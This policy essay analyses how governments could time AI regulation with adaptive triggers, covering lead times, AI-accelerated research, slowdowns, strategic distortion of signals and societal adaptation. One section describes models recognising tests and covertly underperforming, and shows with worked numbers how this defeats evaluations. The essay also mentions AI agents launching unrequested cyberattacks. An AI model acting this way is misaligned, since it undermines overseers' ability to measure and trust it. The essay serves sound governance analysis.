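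Lead times can also grow after a legislature has voted. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is 40 months after the Act entered into force, long enough for time horizons to grow about a thousandfold if they doubled every four months.

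The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because these duties concern sensitive uses of AI more than the abilities of the most advanced models, and other parts of the Act took effect earlier. But a planner who relied on the original date would have had to accommodate a delay of at least 16 months.

### False alarms

An earlier trigger leaves more time for progress to stall before AI reaches the threshold. Suppose each doubling carries a 10 per cent chance that progress stalls for years. If the government sets the trigger at 1/23 of the threshold, progress will stall before reaching the threshold 38 per cent of the time. If it sets the trigger at 1/512, that will happen 61 per cent of the time, so most alarms will be false.

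Amodei describes a similar problem in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A few years earlier, AI resembled the latest consumer app to people who looked only at what it could do at the time, and it was hard to persuade policymakers that it needed special rules. Anthropic also feared that laws written too soon would create pointless duties and miss the most serious risks. It therefore supported transparency laws first, and only in 2026 began to ask for binding tests.

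Imprecise measurement makes false alarms more likely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which at four months per doubling is almost 15 months of progress, or most of the government's lead time.

The doubling time is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But the trigger is sensitive even to a 10 per cent change. A doubling time of 3.6 months puts the trigger at 1/32 of the threshold, and one of 4.4 months puts it at 1/17.

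Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A system can therefore pass through that range quickly without coming much closer to being able to do a month's work. The 20-minute trigger in the table falls within that range.

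Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. A government's choice of signpost could therefore matter more than its whole lead time.

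Naam's objection is strongest for dangers that depend on messy work inside an organisation. A cyberattack may be more like the benchmark tasks, because the attacker can usually check at once whether a step has worked.

Fast growth makes disagreement over where to set a threshold less important. Suppose two experts propose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. AI would reach them 13 months apart with a four-month doubling time, and less than seven months apart with a two-month doubling time. If a government cannot tell who is right and adopts the lower threshold, it acts only a few months too soon even if the higher one was right.

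### AI that speeds up AI research

The doubling time may shrink, because companies use AI to develop the next models. METR studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data about models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

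The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

METR did not measure this acceleration in task lengths, so nobody can simply apply the factor to the doubling time. But if a four-month doubling time did shorten by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, the trigger for an 18-month measure would lie between 1/31 and 1/8,500 of the threshold, a range too wide to be of much use to a legislature.

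Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages:

1. Better models do more research work.
2. This work adds to the total research effort, which also requires computing power for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces better models.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the first stage. Researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up, though on a single task with an easily measured result.

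Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. A government that starts at 1/23 of the threshold, expecting to have 18 months, would have less than 13. To get 18 months, it would have to start at about 1/1,300 of the threshold.

Doubling times cannot keep shrinking forever. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the feedback, although it has not prevented the pace from doubling. Some improvements may also appear only when companies train much larger models. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he expected before METR's report, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating.

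Models' poor judgement could slow the feedback too. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations in November 2026, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A model that excels at speeding up code may still be bad at choosing what to investigate.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have nevertheless brought their dates forward. Previously, the member who expected the fastest progress gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers before 2029. In November 2026, all of them forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If they are right, a law that takes effect 18 months after passage would come too late even if Congress had passed it the day the forecast was written.

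### Approving powers in advance

A government can shorten the lead time by doing the slow parts first. Suppose writing rules, hiring staff and developing tests takes 15 of the 18 months, and applying the rules and tests to a particular model takes the last three. If the legislature approves the powers and pays for the preparation now, only three months of work remain when the trigger is reached. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger rises from 1/23 of the threshold to about three-fifths. With a two-month doubling time, it rises from 1/512 to just over a third. A government can much more easily justify acting against a model that close to being dangerous.

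Amodei's June essay proposes powers that a government could prepare this way. Qualified outsiders would test advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

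Lifland supports a power to block models, but expects the judgements involved to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Approving the power in advance settles whether the government may act at all, a question that could otherwise take up the few months it has, though the disputes over risk would remain.

The lead time for a slowdown may already be mostly political. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses an open letter that called for government support in developing tools to deliberately slow AI development. The project thinks the US government would need little setup time to require American companies to slow down. Officials would still have to decide to do it, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

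RAND has run exercises on such decisions. Girven, who works on them, reports 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities. Policymakers, researchers and industry leaders played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 players per run.

RAND ran one scenario six times. In it, China announced a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, while an American company said it had already built AGI and asked Washington for immediate support. The runs suggested a need for credible ways to check such claims and for the ability to act very quickly.

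*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue AI was responsible, because the agents had spread so far. Players wanted a detailed response plan, faster technical analysis and tougher infrastructure before any such crisis.

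These players needed a different response for each plausible culprit and a quick way to tell which response applied, so a single trigger with a single response would not have helped them much.

The exercises show what players wanted, but not whether having it would have improved their decisions. RAND could test this by giving a prepared plan to half the groups, chosen at random, and comparing what they decide.

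### Building measures before they are needed

A government could also build a measure now instead of waiting for a trigger. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, building the storm barrier 29 years early more than doubled its present cost, while building 18 months early adds less than 5 per cent.

The greater risk is building the wrong thing, so it makes sense to begin with what several later measures would need, such as trained inspectors, secure storage for model weights, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and has since begun working with them. These evaluators may also notice changes sooner than outsiders. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, longer than a two-month doubling time.

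Tests are harder to prepare far ahead because models improve beyond what the tests can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, tests that could still measure models two years later would need tasks 64 times as long. Each would take a person about six months, and someone would have to complete it to establish its length.

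METR's staff can instead estimate how long a task would take people, which gives them a test sooner but a less certain result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November and included tasks that, by its estimate, would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

### Slowing development

If companies developed AI at half the speed, a four-month doubling time would become eight months. The trigger for a measure that takes 18 months to put in place would then rise from 1/23 of the threshold to about 1/5.

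In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown, partly because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He was also responding to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

The essay proposes that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

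The November sequel asks Congress for five kinds of rule, including a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger new model to develop its successors. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment, and may lengthen it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

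Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

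The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would delay later milestones. The figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes:

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
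| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

For the first estimate, the forecasters delayed the pretraining run but let other research continue. Staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, which largely explains why six weeks shrinks to a few days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

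A waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps each new model out of capabilities research for a time. The estimates for the 60–90-day wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A real law would probably start later and cover less. All the estimates also depend on one group's model, and the group had just found that the process being modeled was moving much faster than it expected.

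Anthropic's delay gives the world 2 to 3 more days before dangerous capabilities exist, but it is still useful because it gives Anthropic's safety staff the full six weeks before training starts on this model. But a government that needs 18 months to prepare a measure gains almost nothing from the training delay, and perhaps two months from the longer waiting period.

Slowing development helps more when a government has already prepared. If the doubling time were eight months and the government had only three months of work left, it could wait to start it until models reached about three-quarters of the threshold. None of the delays Anthropic has announced comes close to halving the speed of development.

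## When those being watched respond to the plan

A government that gains time still needs accurate signals to use that time well. The council with the storm barrier can publish its trigger of 33 centimetres without affecting the sea. But a government that publishes a trigger for AI gives developers and rival states a number to stay below. Some AI models may also behave differently when measured.

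### What a published trigger changes

Suppose planners want to know y, the true level of the sea or the true ability of an AI model, and their instrument gives the reading m. For the sea,

m = y + e

where e is the error from waves, weather and faulty gauges. These errors partly cancel out, so the average of many readings is close to y. If somebody can respond to a trigger c, the reading becomes

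m = y + e − g(c)

where g(c) is the amount by which that party lowers the reading because of the trigger. More readings reduce the effect of e but not of g(c), so planners can become very confident in a wrong figure. The distortion can also go the other way, since a state might exaggerate its progress to deter a rival.

Flood planners deal with strategic parties too. A landowner who knows that the council will buy land at 33 centimetres could build on it first to raise the price. A municipality that wants national money for a higher dike could overstate its flood damage. These parties can change the costs, the lead times and some performance signposts, but not the tide gauge readings. The difference from AI is therefore partly one of degree, since flood planners can usually rely on at least one signpost that none of these parties controls, whereas AI regulators get most of their figures from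 the companies they regulate or from tests on those companies' models.

Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, points out that what one group treats as an external uncertainty may be another group's decision. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) calls risks "reactive" when a technology or its operators may respond to a rule, for example by getting round it or provoking a backlash against it.

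### Staying just under a compute limit

ControlAI's proposed training licence applies above 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that had planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ could use 0.99 × 10²⁵ instead and avoid the licence. This is within the rules, and if the regulator only wants smaller training runs, the limit has worked. But the limit is meant to catch capable models, and the developer can make up the lost capability with better algorithms or by letting the finished model calculate for longer before it answers.

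The limit also becomes less meaningful over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper hardware may explain part of that fall. But if the number of calculations needed for a given ability fell equally fast, a developer that stayed at 0.99 × 10²⁵ calculations for two years would then have a model about as capable as one that needed almost 10²⁶ at the start, and the regulator's records would show no change.

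Lowering the limit helps until developers gather just below the new one, and it brings many more companies under the rule. A regulator could instead make the chance of testing a model rise steadily from zero at a tenth of the limit to 100 per cent at the limit. A developer that stays 1 per cent below the limit would still face a 99 per cent chance of a test, so it would gain almost nothing. The regulator could also watch for a cluster of models just under any limit, which would suggest that developers were designing around the rule.

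### States that hide their progress

For about half a century, Australia planned its defence on the assumption that it would have at least ten years' warning of a major attack. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) describes how the country kept a core force and meant to expand it if intelligence showed that the danger was growing. This was in effect an adaptive plan, with intelligence as its signpost. The government explained in 1987 that it trusted this signpost because an attacker would need ships and aircraft that no country could acquire in secret, and would take years to learn to use them.

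The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020) abandoned the assumption that Australia would have ten years' warning of a major attack, only four years after an official paper had implied that no such attack was likely for 20 years. By then China had the forces to threaten Australia, and Dibb and Brabin-Smith note that intentions can change much faster than fleets. Cyberattacks may come with no warning. Britain had a similar Ten Year Rule between the world wars. According to the Lowy Institute, it quietly let the rule lapse in November 1933, less than six years before it went to war.

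A large data centre is hard to hide, but a state can easily hide a better algorithm or a finished model that it runs only in a secure building. Suppose a government watching a rival sets its trigger at 1/23 of the dangerous level, which should give it 18 months to prepare if AI ability doubles every four months. If the rival keeps each model secret for a year, its real ability is eight times what outsiders can see. When the government sees the rival reach the trigger, the rival has already passed a third of the dangerous level, and the government has six months left instead of 18.

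If the length of the secrecy is h, the highest safe trigger becomes

c × 2^(−(L + h)/d)

With 12 months of secrecy, the trigger would have to be set at 1/181 of the dangerous level. But the rival chooses h, the length of the secrecy. If it knows the trigger, it can keep showing old models and hide everything new, and then no trigger is low enough.

Forecasts can also cause trouble by influencing the outcomes they predict. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) discusses this effect, known as "performative prediction". If American officials expect a secret Chinese breakthrough and speed up their own programme, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up theirs, and the forecast may come true.

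Better intelligence would solve only part of the problem. Dibb and Brabin-Smith cite the scholar Richard Betts, who argues that when a surprise attack succeeds, someone has usually raised the alarm, but leaders did not believe the warning or feared that responding would make the crisis worse.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, or perform worse than it can without saying so. In November 2026 OpenAI reported signs of both in its own models, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* and the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can do either without planning to deceive anyone. For example, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests, it may have learned to behave well only in those.

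Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. Testers will see the shortcut in 1 per cent of tests. If the rule allows 2 per cent, the model passes. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 only makes the wrong result look more certain.

A model that underperforms on tests delays the trigger. If it can complete 16-hour tasks but performs as though its limit were four hours, it appears two doublings less capable than it is. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger comes eight months late, which uses up nearly half of an 18-month lead time.

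In this case the developer may be as mistaken as the regulator. Penalties for false reporting do not help much when a company honestly reports what its tests showed.

### What defence planners do about opponents

Defence planners assume they have opponents, and some use the same family of methods as flood planners. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) applies Robust Decision Making to the mix of air-launched weapons the United States should buy. It tests different mixes against many thousands of possible 20-year sequences of military campaigns.

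The share of possible cases that a plan copes with can mislead when an opponent can choose the case. A dike that copes with 95 per cent of possible storms will probably cope with the next one, because low dikes do not make storms more severe. But an enemy who knows a stockpile's weakness has a reason to start a campaign that exploits it, so a stockpile that copes with 95 per cent of possible campaigns may still fail in the next war. Planners should therefore look at the worst case an opponent could bring about, as well as at how many cases go well.

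Not all defence uses face this difficulty. *Multi-objective robust decision-making approach to a joint problem under deep uncertainty* (2026) deals with planning military fleets and their staff together. This planning is hard mainly because fleets last for decades and the armed forces mostly cannot hire experienced staff from outside.

Red teaming, in which colleagues play the opponent and attack the plan, usually happens after the plan is finished. Popper wants planners to do it while writing the plan, and to treat any policy in an adversarial setting as an experiment that will need correction. An AI regulator could cheaply red-team a proposed trigger before publishing it by asking former employees of AI companies how they would stay below it.

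This advice is sensible but has little track record. Popper knew of no complete example of such a process in American national security, and the weapons study was a proof of concept.

### Flexibility and commitment

An adaptive plan is open to revision, so the people it restricts have a reason to press for changes. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the European Commission announced plans to revise the AI Act, which had not yet fully come into force. Commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had reportedly pressed the European Union to be less strict with large American AI companies. Groups that had campaigned for the Act feared losing the protections they had won.

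How much pressure is worthwhile depends on the chance of success. Suppose a rule will cost a company €50 million a year for five years. If a campaign has a 20 per cent chance of getting the rule repealed immediately, the company can spend up to €50 million on it without expecting a loss. If the chance is 2 per cent, it can spend only €5 million.

A rigid rule attracts less pressure but may be wrong. A parliament that fixed a compute limit for ten years would protect it from lobbyists, but more efficient algorithms would make the limit useless.

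Kolt and colleagues looked at four prominent sets of AI rules and guidance, from the United States, China and the European Union. All could change, but none specified what information should prompt a change. A new president revoked one of them, an American executive order from 2023, in January 2025. No rule can anticipate every contingency, so they do not think the missing detail is necessarily a defect. But a government that never said what evidence would change its mind can more easily present a concession as a response to new evidence.

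One compromise is to set the objective and the procedure in law and let the regulator change the measurements. The law might require outside confirmation of a dangerous model's safeguards, while the regulator could update the tests each year and publish its reasons. The law could also make rules harder to loosen than to tighten, for instance by requiring a six-month wait and an independent report first. However, a rule that turns out to be too strict would then stay in force longer.

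Commitments between developers have a further problem, which a small example shows. Two developers, A and B, can each stop or continue building a dangerous model. Higher numbers are better for the developer concerned:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose each of two developers promises to stop if the other stops. The promise holds if each can immediately see what the other is doing, because a developer that continues makes the other continue too, and gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

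If neither can see the other, A does better by continuing whether B stops (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both continue and each gets 1. Letting only A see B is not enough, because B would know that A could continue in secret and would have no reason to stop.

Observation does not have to be perfect. If the chance of catching a secret project in time is p, continuing in secret is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, which is less than 3 when p is above one-third. But if a secret lead is worth 10 instead of 4, p has to be above about 78 per cent.

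In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) find a similar problem with a promise between states. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government can give itself a strong reason to keep a promise, for instance by staking its reputation on it, but powerful AI might make the gain from breaking the promise far greater than the loss of reputation. The leaders who made the promise may also change their minds or lose office. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether AI would give the United States such an advantage, because a modest reassurance may then be enough.

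The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the developers think the model is. If A and B both believed that continuing alone was worth only 2, because the model might escape their control, each would prefer to stop as long as it thought the other more likely than not to stop. They would then need much less monitoring. Anthropic's conditional promise to match its competitors' precautions does need monitoring, because it applies only if the company has strong evidence of what they are doing.

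### Making signals harder to distort

Several signposts are better than one if different people control them. A developer reports how much computing power it used, but a chip maker knows what it sold, a utility knows how much electricity the data centre used, and customers know about accidents. A single decision to hide a project could still distort all of these signposts, and each extra one adds to the risk of a false alarm.

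Outside evaluators have less reason than a company to avoid declaring that a model has reached a threshold. They cannot stop a model from recognising their tests, but they can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. In the earlier example, 500 tests would show about five forbidden shortcuts, while records of 500 ordinary tasks would contain about 50. The difference would reveal the problem if the evaluators could recognise the shortcuts. This comparison is possible only once the model is in use, so evaluators should start with its use inside the company. They cannot make the comparison for a secret state project, because outsiders have no access to it.

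A government could also shift the burden of proof by requiring a developer to show that a model is safe enough before using it. The developer would then no longer gain by delaying a test or withholding data, because missing evidence would count against it. However, a model that underperforms in testing would still produce the low score that its developer needs. The developer should therefore also have to show that its tests brought out the model's full ability, which may be much harder.

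Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe also holds back harmless ones. Suppose two models in 100 are dangerous, and developers can prove the safety of 80 per cent of the harmless ones. The rule then stops the two dangerous models and about 20 harmless ones. That may be justified if the dangerous models could cause a catastrophe, but not if they would only produce a few bad translations.

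A plan can start strict and include a way to loosen the rules later. Davis (2012), in a review of RAND's work on planning for national security, describes a "safety valve" strategy from a study of climate policy. It begins with a crash programme to cut pollution and slows down if the cost gets too high. It did reasonably well in almost all the futures the researchers considered, while a crash programme without the valve did well in only a few. But cost then becomes another signpost that the regulated companies can distort. Those that want weaker rules have a reason to report high costs, so somebody else should measure them.

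Writing triggers into law makes them harder to ignore, but Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, found that the triggers for revising eight European digital laws, including the AI Act, were almost entirely discretionary. Six of the laws used phrases such as "where appropriate". Under the AI Act, the Commission may propose a revision in response to a technological breakthrough, but it doesn't have to. In all eight laws, only the Commission can start the revision process.

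Schrepel proposes that national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups should also be able to start a review once a set threshold is reached. This would help when the Commission is under pressure to do nothing. But lobbyists could take advantage of it by persuading one friendly government to reopen a rule they dislike, so the law should state which evidence justifies a review.

An article in the JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, goes further and suggests passing laws now that take effect automatically as AI advances. Such laws would deal with the reluctant leaders Betts describes. But they would also give developers a fixed target, possibly for years, so they suit signposts that are hard to distort, such as a confirmed attack, better than compute figures or test scores.

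### Measures that help whatever the signal says

Because people may react to a rule, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators plan to cope with harm as well as to prevent it. Bernardi and colleagues develop this idea for AI under the name of societal adaptation. They take the capabilities of AI and its spread as given, and ask how the rest of society could change so that it suffers less. They distinguish three kinds of measure, which for a cyberattack on a power grid or water supply might look like this:

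| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | Better detection of intruders, and agreements between countries to prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Stop the attack from doing harm | AI tools for defenders, and networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Backup systems, plans for quick repairs, and compensation |

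None of these measures requires knowing which model the attackers used or when it became dangerous. A backup water pump works equally well whether the model came from a company that stayed just under the compute limit, a secret state project or a developer whose tests missed the danger.

Bernardi and colleagues expect such measures to become more important as AI gets cheaper. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3. They think supervising ever smaller developers would become impractical and undesirable. Adaptation could also let people keep using abilities that a regulator might otherwise restrict. For example, a model's knowledge of viruses can help both terrorists and medical students.

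These measures have limits too. Attackers respond to defences, so protecting one power company may only shift attacks to a weaker one. Backup systems cost money every year, even if nobody attacks. And there is no remedy for human extinction, or perhaps for a lasting loss of control over AI, so for these dangers adaptation can only supplement prevention.

Davis recommends a similar mixture for national security. Planners should prepare specific responses to the changes they can foresee, with signals to trigger them, and keep general capabilities for shocks they cannot plan for in detail. Each shock may be unlikely, but many are possible. If 20 independent shocks each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 88 per cent.

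General capabilities are most useful if people can use them quickly. Davis describes how American forces in the 1990s could not have dealt with wars that began with little warning. Even a fairly small force with precision weapons would have made success possible in many more of those cases, if it could arrive fast enough and allies helped.

An AI policy planner who doubts a signpost can ask how quickly each measure would work if the warning never came. A government could set up a compensation scheme after an attack and still help most of the victims, but a hospital that needs two years to install backup systems has to start before anyone knows whether an attack will happen.
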